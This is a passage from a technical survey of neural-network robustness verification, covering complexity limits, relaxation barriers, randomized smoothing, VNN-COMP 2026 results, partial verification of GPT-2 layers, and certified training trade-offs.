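The proof again starts from 3SAT. Wang and colleagues turn the list of clauses into a network whose maximum output is above 0.99 if some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause, and at most 0.01 otherwise. An estimate of the maximum that is off by at most 0.49 is above 0.5 in the first case and at most 0.5 in the second, so it solves the 3SAT problem. A similar construction shows that the task is also as hard as proving that a logical formula is always true.

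No fast procedure can convert every network into an equivalent one with tight intervals unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. Running IBP on the converted network would quickly give the original network's output range, which is NP-hard to compute. This limit is computational, so it applies to every sound method, however refined its bound. But like the earlier hardness result, it concerns the hardest networks, and a developer can train a network to be easy to verify.

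### Relaxing one neuron at a time

The smallest convex region that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle, with the ReLU itself as the two lower sides and CROWN's upper line as the third. CROWN replaces the two lower sides with a single line, so its region is larger. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that no method that encloses each ReLU in its own convex region can give a tighter bound than the triangle. They also proved that keeping the exact ReLUs but attaching a multiplier to each equation in the network gives the same best possible bound.

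To find out how much this barrier matters, they computed the best bound exactly by solving linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table covers two networks that classify handwritten digits, each with 200 ReLUs, when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.1. Except in the attack column, the figures are upper limits on the share of test images that an attacker could make the network misclassify.

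| Training | Errors found by attack | Exact solver | Best single-neuron bound | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On a relaxed bound | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver ran out of time on some images for the first network, so the true figure is between 16.3% and 34.4%. Even the best single-neuron bound is nearly twice the upper end of that range. For the second network, the barrier loosens the bound by less than three percentage points. The precision a relaxation loses therefore depends heavily on the network's training.

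A two-input function shows how the triangle relaxation loses precision. The larger of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1. At x = y = 1, the ReLU's input and output are both 0, but the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.5, so the upper bound is 1.5.

Rewriting the network can't always make the bounds exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact single-neuron bounds on every box. Yet max(x, y) never falls when x or y rises, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there. With a suitable network, IBP can be exact for functions of one input that only rise or only fall, and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for convex ones such as |x|.

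### Relaxing many neurons together

A joint relaxation captures how the outputs of several neurons relate. For example, on the unit square, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, so ReLU(x − y) + y is at most 1, which is its exact maximum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that such relaxations can't always be exact, even if they treat whole layers jointly. They also formalized their proofs in Lean.

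In their example, the first part of a network maps a square of inputs to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The second part takes a point (u₁, u₂) in this shape and computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The smallest value on the shape is 1. But any convex region that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. The best layer-by-layer lower bound is therefore at most 0, which is at least 1 below the true minimum. Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises this error to at least 1,000.

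Treating several consecutive layers jointly doesn't solve the problem either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, Mao and colleagues separate the two parts of the network with layers that only copy values, adding enough of them that no joint relaxation spans both parts.

Adding neurons can restore exact bounds. In the example, the output f is never below 1, so replacing it with 1 + ReLU(f − 1) leaves the output unchanged but raises the lower bound to 1, because a ReLU is never negative. Mao and colleagues proved that additions of this kind make the best layer-by-layer relaxation exact for any network on a given input region. But the construction uses the true minimum and maximum, which the verifier was supposed to find.

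They say single-neuron relaxations cannot do this, but the comparison is between two different tasks. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of f on the region, even plain IBP gives exact bounds for M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m)), which equals f there. The negative result about max(x, y) concerns a harder task, in which one network must give exact bounds on every box.

Splitting the inputs also works, and doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. We can divide the square into four pieces according to whether each of the two ReLUs in the first part of the example is active. These pieces map to the triangle, the two axes and the origin. Each of these is convex, so a joint relaxation is exact on every piece, and the lowest of the four bounds is 1. In general, this works only if the image of each piece stays convex through every layer.

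Branch and bound makes such splits automatically, though it may need exponentially many. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and with the stopping rules they define, the best joint relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one. In one example it needs exponentially fewer. But each piece takes more work with the joint relaxation, so the proof isn't always faster.

### Smoothing noise grows with the image

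Randomized smoothing needs no relaxation, but it works poorly against attackers who change every pixel slightly. If an image has d values and an attacker changes each by ε, the total change has length ε√d. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels and three colors, so d is about 150,000. Changing every value by 8 of the 255 brightness levels gives a length of 12.2. If the top class gets 75% of the votes, certifying the image against changes of that length requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 18, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, a standard deviation of 1 already reduced accuracy on unattacked images to 44%.

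Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that other kinds of noise must grow in the same way. Let δ be the top class's lead over the runner-up, as a share of the votes. Suppose that for every possible classifier, a lead larger than δ guarantees that no change of up to ε per value can alter the answer. Then the average squared noise per value must be at least

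ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²).

The proof relies on the guarantee holding for every classifier. If shifting the noise by an allowed change raised the probability of some event by more than δ, a classifier that tested for that event could break the guarantee. The shifted and unshifted noise must therefore be hard to tell apart, which requires the noise to spread widely in the direction of the shift. An attacker can make a change of length ε√d in each of at least d/2 perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared spreads in these directions add up, so the total squared noise is at least of order ε²d², or ε²d per value.

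For the ImageNet attack and a lead of 50 percentage points, the formula requires noise with a typical size of about 0.61, far less than the Gaussian's 18. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out noise that works much better than Gaussian noise for pictures of this size. But it shows that the noise must grow in proportion to √d, as Gaussian noise does, so it eventually overwhelms any picture whose values have a fixed range. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly found that, when the noise for each pixel is drawn independently from the same distribution, Gaussian noise already has essentially the best dependence on d.

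A method can avoid this limit by using more information than the votes. For example, if it examines the classifier's weights, its bound doesn't have to hold for every classifier with the same vote shares.

### Coverage for each individual input

Conformal prediction also assumes very little, so it cannot promise 90% coverage for every individual input. Suppose a method did promise this for every data distribution, using 1,000 calibration examples. Suppose also that inputs vary continuously, so the exact same input is unlikely to occur twice.

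Suppose only one case in a billion falls inside a small region around an input x. Suppose also that a second world is the same except that, inside this region, the correct answer is always some label t. The calibration examples all miss the region with probability 99.9999%, so the method almost always receives the same data in both worlds and produces the same set for x. That set must contain t at least 90% of the time in the second world, so it must contain t almost as often in the first.

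The label t was arbitrary, so every label must appear in the set about 90% of the time. With 1,000 classes, the set contains at least about 900 labels on average. If the answer can be any real number, the set's expected length is infinite. A method that ignores the input and returns every label 90% of the time and no labels otherwise does just as well.

More computation does not change this, because the calibration data contain no information about the region. More data help only if the region stays the same size. A group that makes up 1% of cases has about ten members among 1,000 examples, just above the nine that split conformal prediction needs to give an informative set at 90% coverage. One can also assume that similar inputs have similar answers, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

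### Offline learning without data coverage

The same argument with two indistinguishable environments applies to decisions. Suppose action A always pays 0.5 and the data contain only action A. In one environment action B pays 1, and in the other it pays 0. Both environments produce the same data, so any learner chooses B with the same probability p in both. Compared with the best action, it loses 0.5(1 − p) on average in the first environment and 0.5p in the second. These losses add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, no matter how much data the learner has.

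A pessimistic learner sets p to 0 and loses 0.5 if B is the good action. This is consistent with the theorem about pessimistic value iteration, because the learner still matches the only policy the data cover, which is to always choose A.

With n trials of B, the loss can shrink, but no faster than 1/√n, the rate in Xiao and colleagues' lower bound. Suppose B pays 1 with probability ½ + g in one environment and ½ − g in the other, and otherwise pays 0. If g is 1/(4√n), the probability of any event in the data differs by at most about ½ between the environments. The learner's chances of choosing wrongly in the two environments then add up to at least about ½, so in one of them it loses at least about g/4, or 1/(16√n), on average. Cutting this minimum loss tenfold requires 100 times as many trials of B, and extra records of A don't help.

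A learner can avoid the limit by trying B, or by knowing something about how the two actions' rewards are related. For example, if rewards are linear in a few known features, trials of other actions may reveal B's reward.

### Checking every string

Similarly, a tester who can only send text to a language model and read its answers must try every string to soundly declare that the model never gives a forbidden answer. If the tester skips one string, another model could give the forbidden answer on that string and behave identically on all the others. The tester would see the same evidence from both models and so would make the same declaration about the second, where it would be false. Testing strings at random hardly helps. If only one string produces the forbidden answer, the tester must try half of all strings to have a 50% chance of finding it.

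The number of strings grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 2.5 billion strings of two tokens, which a tester could try, but about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten. At a billion billion queries per second, trying all the ten-token strings would take about 3 × 10²¹ years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that verification over all strings up to a given length is infeasible for a black-box tester, and that practical verification needs inputs with more structure. For example, a form with five yes-or-no fields produces only 32 possible prompts.

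They also propose approximating a simple transformer by a *weighted automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that existing tools can analyze. But their conversion joins every pair of strings up to a chosen length and records the model's output for each in a table. The table grows exponentially with that length, so the conversion still requires exponential computation. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of only two, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

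If the tester accepts a small failure rate, the counting bound no longer depends on prompt length, because it is based on how many random prompts the tester tries rather than how many strings exist. But the guarantee covers only the distribution those prompts came from, and an attacker can choose a string that is very unlikely under that distribution.

A verifier with access to the weights faces no information limit, because the weights determine the model's response to every string. But it has to find the worst response among all those strings, and the limits on computation and on the chosen bound still apply.

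## What verification competitions show about scale

The best evidence of how large a network today's verifiers can handle in practice comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which researchers have run every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

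### How the competition works

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. One such property is that changing each pixel of a given image by up to ε never changes a classifier's answer. A tool can report that the property holds, supply a counterexample, or give no answer. All tools read networks and properties in shared file formats, and each team chooses one of three cloud computers that cost the same to rent. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. For most benchmarks (sets of related problems), the time limits total at most six hours.

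A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a proof, so they count one as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much toward the final score as one with 1,080.

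### Results in 2026

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
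| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, and won the competition as it has every year since 2021. Vibecheck settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Their group's older verifier, nnenum, which doesn't use a graphics processor, settled 1,378 problems and came eleventh.

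SuperSimple settled 1,551 problems, or 46%. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, because many proofs require branch and bound, which SuperSimple doesn't use. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, built it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It settled 149 of the 150 problems in a malware detection benchmark.

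Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. The competition still includes the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tried to verify in 2017, when some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems on these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Participants help choose these problems, so they are not a random sample of what developers might want to verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and Bak's group proposed three. A benchmark also needs votes from at least half of the participants to enter the regular track, which favors networks that many tools can process.

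### Which networks the tools verified

The totals hide large differences in the size of the networks and the number of inputs that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
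| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 18 | 18 |

Almost a third of all the problems concern the sentence classifiers, which share one tiny design with 128 hidden neurons. They check, for example, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model first converts the sentence into numbers, and the network classifies 30 of them. The tools verify only this network, not the language model.

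The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 problems let an attacker change only one pixel. Such a small change leaves most ReLUs stable, so a linear bound loses little precision. The lattice networks and image generators can also be large, but they have so few inputs that a verifier can split the input range directly.

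The vision transformers are much harder, although they have at most 76,000 parameters and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255. The α,β-CROWN team had simplified these models to two or three layers, and the models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. They account for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to settle. The team had removed the problems that a basic version of CROWN could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than a random selection would have been.

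Slow verification also makes it hard to tell which of two networks is more robust. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and it timed out on 2,994. In one pair of networks, it certified the narrower network on 66.0% of test images and timed out on 6.6%. It certified the wider one on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. If both networks are robust on all the unsettled images, the narrower is robust on 72.6% of images and the wider on 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust.

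The competition has grown faster than the networks in it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with the same point system and choice of computers. But the largest network in 2026, VGG-16, has been available as a benchmark since 2022. It is about the size of the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has 58 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and about 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers.

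### Wrong answers from verifiers

A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its implementation has a bug. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the regular track that the organizers judged wrong. Agate gave 955, and its developer attributes many of them to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. An engineer would catch a false counterexample by running the network on it. False proofs are more dangerous because they make an unsafe network look safe, but the organizers' count does not separate the two kinds of error.

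NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. Its 963 correct answers on those classifiers earned 9,630 points, but the 86 wrong ones lost it 12,900. If it had left all 94 questions unanswered, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore created SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some of which have hidden counterexamples that ordinary gradient search is unlikely to find. If a verifier claims a proof for one of these, the hidden counterexample shows that the proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 problems and got the last one wrong, which was its only wrong answer in the regular track. The penalty for that error put it behind Vibecheck, which settled 53 without a known error. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

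The vision transformer benchmark provides no such test. The α,β-CROWN team, which created it, removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a program that declared every property true would probably get full marks. The team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but on the CIFAR-100 classifiers it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

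SobolBox, one of the competitors, openly gives unsound answers. It samples a network's inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It got full marks on two benchmarks this way.

Rounding can make contradictory answers both count as correct. The organizers give full points for a counterexample whose outputs miss the required violation by up to 0.0001, but they don't treat it as evidence against another tool's proof. In the extended track, an adaptive cruise control benchmark had 50 problems. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51, so for at least one problem both a proof and a counterexample were counted as correct.

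In the long term, the organizers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Memory limits

Verifying larger networks takes more memory as well as more time. Standard versions of CROWN keep all the network's weights and linear-bound coefficients on one GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried two ways of splitting them across two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models.

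*Tensor parallelism* splits each matrix among processors, which each do part of the multiplication. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. In deeper networks, exact CROWN bounds for the hidden neurons would require extra communication between processors, so the researchers used interval bounds for some neurons. The final bounds remained sound but became looser with depth. They differed from single-processor CROWN bounds by less than a millionth for a digit classifier with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

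*Fully sharded data parallelism* splits only the storage. Each processor holds half of every weight matrix, collects the other half just before using the matrix, and then discards that half. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks, a smaller drop than with tensor parallelism because each processor still holds all the coefficients.

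Neither method removes the main obstacle for branch and bound, which is the memory needed to store α-CROWN's adjustable slopes. Each subproblem needs its own slope for every unstable ReLU and every property under test, and the verifier processes thousands of subproblems at once. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights didn't reduce peak memory, which rose slightly from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. One of the competition's vision transformers has only 0.3 megabytes of weights, but verifying it took about a gigabyte of memory on each processor.

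Processing fewer subproblems at once reduces the memory needed but slows the search. With 512 subproblems at a time instead of 4,096, the digit classifier needed only 212 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest splitting the slopes across processors as the next step.

### Trading certainty for probability

NNV and its successor n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, compute sound bounds for small networks. To avoid some of these computational demands on larger networks, they can instead use conformal prediction, which involves running the network on sampled inputs and using the outputs to estimate a region that will contain most other outputs. This takes little more memory than ordinary use of the network.

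A guarantee based on sampling covers a random input from the allowed range, so an attacker can still choose one of the rare bad inputs that the sample missed. The competition's scoring has no separate category for probabilistic answers, so a probabilistic "holds" gets as many points as a proof.

### Attempts on GPT-style models

Researchers have verified some small language transformers from input to output. The text classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested had at most six layers, and the attacker could alter the numbers representing only one word at a time. For GPT-style models, which generate text, researchers have so far proved bounds on parts of the network.

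*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the attention in the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers when the input changes slightly. For each layer, it checked 480 combinations of five text samples, twelve *attention heads* (units that compute attention separately) and eight word positions. The calculation took about a second per sample for the first layer. The method also worked on the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a larger version. CROWN gave better results than interval bounds on small models but worse results on GPT-2.

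*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simplified stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A stand-in represents one layer's activity as a short list of features with readable labels, such as "cultivating a pathogen". Ladner and Althoff prove a limit, δ, on how far any number in the stand-in's output can be from the number it should reproduce. For one type of stand-in at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a δ below 1, but rewording a sentence can change the model's own activity by about as much. Later layers had larger gaps. Retraining the stand-in at layer 6 with a loss based on computed bounds reduced δ by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features could then be proven to stay active under rewording.

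The proofs apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff ran reworded sentences through the model, recorded the activity at each layer, and verified the stand-in over the region those recordings span. They didn't compute bounds from the input through all the earlier layers because, they write, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". A rewording they didn't try could therefore produce activity outside the region, where the limit doesn't apply, and the proofs don't restrict the model's final output. The developers of NeuralSAT present ZonoGPT (2026) as a step toward verifying large GPT models.

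## What training against worst-case bounds does to accuracy

*Certified training*, unlike ordinary training, takes account of how hard the finished network will be to verify. It minimizes a computed bound on the worst-case loss, or a mix that includes one. This can raise certified accuracy from almost zero to more than 60% on a standard image benchmark, but the resulting networks classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones, sometimes much less.

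### Training on interval bounds

A classifier normally learns by lowering a loss that is high when the correct class scores poorly against the others. Gowal and colleagues add a second loss based on interval bound propagation (IBP). They calculate it as if the network had given the correct class the lower limit of its score and every other class the upper limit.

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3.5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and IBP bounds these scores by [2, 5] and [1, 3] when an attacker can alter the picture. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(2 − 3.5)) = 0.20, and the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(3 − 2)) = 1.31. Training minimizes the average over all training images of

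κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss.

Because IBP is sound, no allowed change to the picture can cause a loss above 1.31.

Training is unstable if it uses the full radius from the start. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. They then slowly lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target, which can be larger than the radius they will later certify.

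The network gradually adapts to the bound. A ReLU that stays inactive for every allowed input outputs exactly 0, so it adds no width to the next layer's intervals. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) notes that IBP training switches off many neurons in this way. This tightens the bounds but leaves less of the network for classification. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with ε at 8/255 (8 of the 255 brightness levels), IBP alone proved that the error of Gowal and colleagues' network was at most 68.44%. A much slower exact solver lowered this bound only to 67.96%.

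IBP slows training less than *adversarial training* does, which trains on images that a gradient attack has altered. For a small network on handwritten digits, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training.

The loss of accuracy can be severe. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, ordinary training gave an error of 48.84% on unaltered images, and IBP training gave 84.04%. In return, Gowal and colleagues proved that an attacker who changed each pixel by one brightness level could not push the IBP-trained classifier's error above 93.87%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%, so the bound is better than chance, but few people would want to use a classifier with such a high error.

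### Clean and certified accuracy in 2026

Later methods lose less accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy for networks with the same seven-layer design. The results come from Mao and colleagues and three works from 2026: *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma), and the distillation work by Melis and colleagues. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

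| Training | Source | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mao and colleagues | 91.3% / – | 91.3% / – | 48.0% / – |
| Adversarial | Mao and colleagues | 88.7% / about 0 | 78.7% / about 0 | 46.8% / about 0 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 42.1% / 27.4% |
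| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

The best certified networks lose about ten percentage points of clean accuracy at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and more than 35 at the larger one, where the proof still fails on nearly two thirds of the images. The loss almost disappears on easy problems. For handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 99.2% for MTL-IBP and 99.5% for ordinary training.

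The "about 0" for adversarial training comes from ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma checked 500 images for similar networks and certified 1.2%, 0% and 17.4% on the three benchmarks. If the true share for Mao and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet network were also 17.4%, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the first ten images could be certified, so their figure for that network may be too low.

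### Why the looser bound trains better networks

Training with a tighter bound often gives worse results, even though a tighter bound proves more about any given network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained one small network for handwritten digits with each of five bounds, at ε = 0.3. IBP, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while CROWN, the tightest on an ordinary network, gave 70.2%. On CIFAR-10, IBP reached 29.0% and CROWN ran out of memory. The other three bounds, all tighter than IBP, reached at most 24.3%.

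With a perfect optimizer, training with a bound that is always at least as tight as another could not give lower certified accuracy. At the weights that give the highest certified accuracy under the looser bound, the tighter bound certifies all the same images and possibly more. One of the five bounds, *hBox*, is always at least as tight as IBP, yet it reached only 83.7% on the digits, so its shortfall must come from the search for good weights. CROWN may have the same problem, but this argument doesn't cover it because CROWN is looser than IBP on some networks.

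Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. An example is ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a weight w between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN's lower line for the ReLU switches from flat to sloping at w = 0, so its bound drops from the correct value of 1 just below that point to w, which is close to 0, just above it. If w is 0.1, following the gradient to raise the bound increases w slowly, although decreasing w to just below 0 would raise the bound to 1 at once.

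The other proposed cause is *sensitivity*. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where the limits u and l both depend on the weights of earlier layers. When the first layer's weights move along a line, the final bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow with every layer. For four layers of weights with 100 neurons each, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a degree of up to 18 million. The actual degree may be lower, but such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. IBP's bound is piecewise linear under the same change.

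The four tighter bounds the researchers tested were each discontinuous, highly sensitive or both, while IBP was neither. That fits the explanation, but five bounds are a small sample, and they differ in other ways too. The researchers also tried altering the bounds to remove these defects, but fixing one property usually harmed another, and no altered version beat IBP. Tightness still mattered when they changed it alone. Widening IBP's intervals by 1 on each side before every ReLU lowered certified accuracy to 80.0%, and widening them by 3 lowered it to 45.4%.

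Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to those weights, which removes jumps and flattens shallow dips. With ordinary gradients, IBP gave a certified accuracy of 91.23%, and DeepPoly, a tighter bound mathematically identical to CROWN, gave 90.04%. With smoothing, DeepPoly did better, at 91.88% against 90.46% for IBP. This supports the claim that the search for good weights was the obstacle, but DeepPoly's best result beat IBP's best by only 0.65 points. The amount of smoothing also has to be chosen carefully, because too little leaves the shallow dips in place and too much flattens the loss until no useful minimum remains.

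### Training on losses that are not bounds

Developers made larger gains by giving up soundness during training. *SABR* first attacks an image to find a bad input within the allowed box. It then computes interval bounds over a much smaller box around that input. The smaller box gives tighter bounds, but the worst input may lie outside it, so the loss may be lower than the true worst case.

*MTL-IBP* blends two losses:

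α × IBP loss + (1 − α) × loss on the attacked image.

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss on the attacked image and the IBP loss. For example, if the true worst-case loss is 1, the IBP loss is 5 and the loss on the attacked image is 0.8, then setting α to 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.842. This is closer to the true loss than the IBP loss is, but it is not an upper bound because it is below 1.

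These shortcuts don't weaken the final certificates. After training, a sound verifier that uses branch and bound checks the network, and its proofs hold no matter how the network was trained. Training only affects how many proofs the verifier can find. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, sound IBP training gave 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP, which uses an unsound loss, gave 78.8% and 64.4%.

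Mao and colleagues also compared how tight IBP's bounds were on the trained networks. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest bounds. Training a network to have tight IBP bounds restricts its weights more than necessary when a stronger verifier will do the final check. At larger radii the pattern was less clear, and relaxing the restriction could lower certified accuracy.

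### How much depends on tuning

Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so it is hard to judge which method is better from one pair of scores for each. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared *Pareto fronts*. A method's front is the set of its networks that no other network from the same method matches or beats on both measures.

The researchers tested four methods with the same network design and let an optimizer choose the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius and other settings together. Each method got three searches of 100 trials on each benchmark. To save time, they used fast incomplete bounds to measure certified accuracy during the searches. They then ran α,β-CROWN on selected networks from each front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

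The tuning alone produced large gains. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR had reached 30.6% clean and 21.0% certified accuracy in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, which was itself meant to tune every method fairly. In the new search, it reached 42.1% clean and 27.4% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, CROWN-IBP, an older method that uses CROWN only for the final bounds, rose from 67.6% to 76.3% in clean accuracy and from 57.1% to 60.9% in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues traced some of the improvement to the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

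Progress has nearly stopped at the larger CIFAR-10 radius. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of images there in 2018. With careful tuning, plain IBP certifies 35.4%, about the same as the methods meant to replace it, though SABR and MTL-IBP are three or four points more accurate on clean images. Melis and colleagues report better results for SortNet, a different kind of network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. It reaches 54.8% clean accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

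Most of these figures are probably too high for new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to make their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, choosing the settings on a fifth of the training images instead. Every front was strictly worse at the smaller radius, and nearly all were at the larger one. Holding back images can also leave fewer to train on, which may explain part of the drop. Tuning on the test images doesn't invalidate a proof about a particular test image, but it inflates the estimated share of future images that the developer can certify.

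Comparing methods fairly also takes a long time. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged, so much of the extra time was unnecessary for comparing methods.

### Learning from a teacher

Adversarially trained networks keep most of their clean accuracy and withstand known attacks well, but verifiers can rarely certify them. Two works from 2026 use such a network as a teacher for a certifiable one, a technique called *distillation*.

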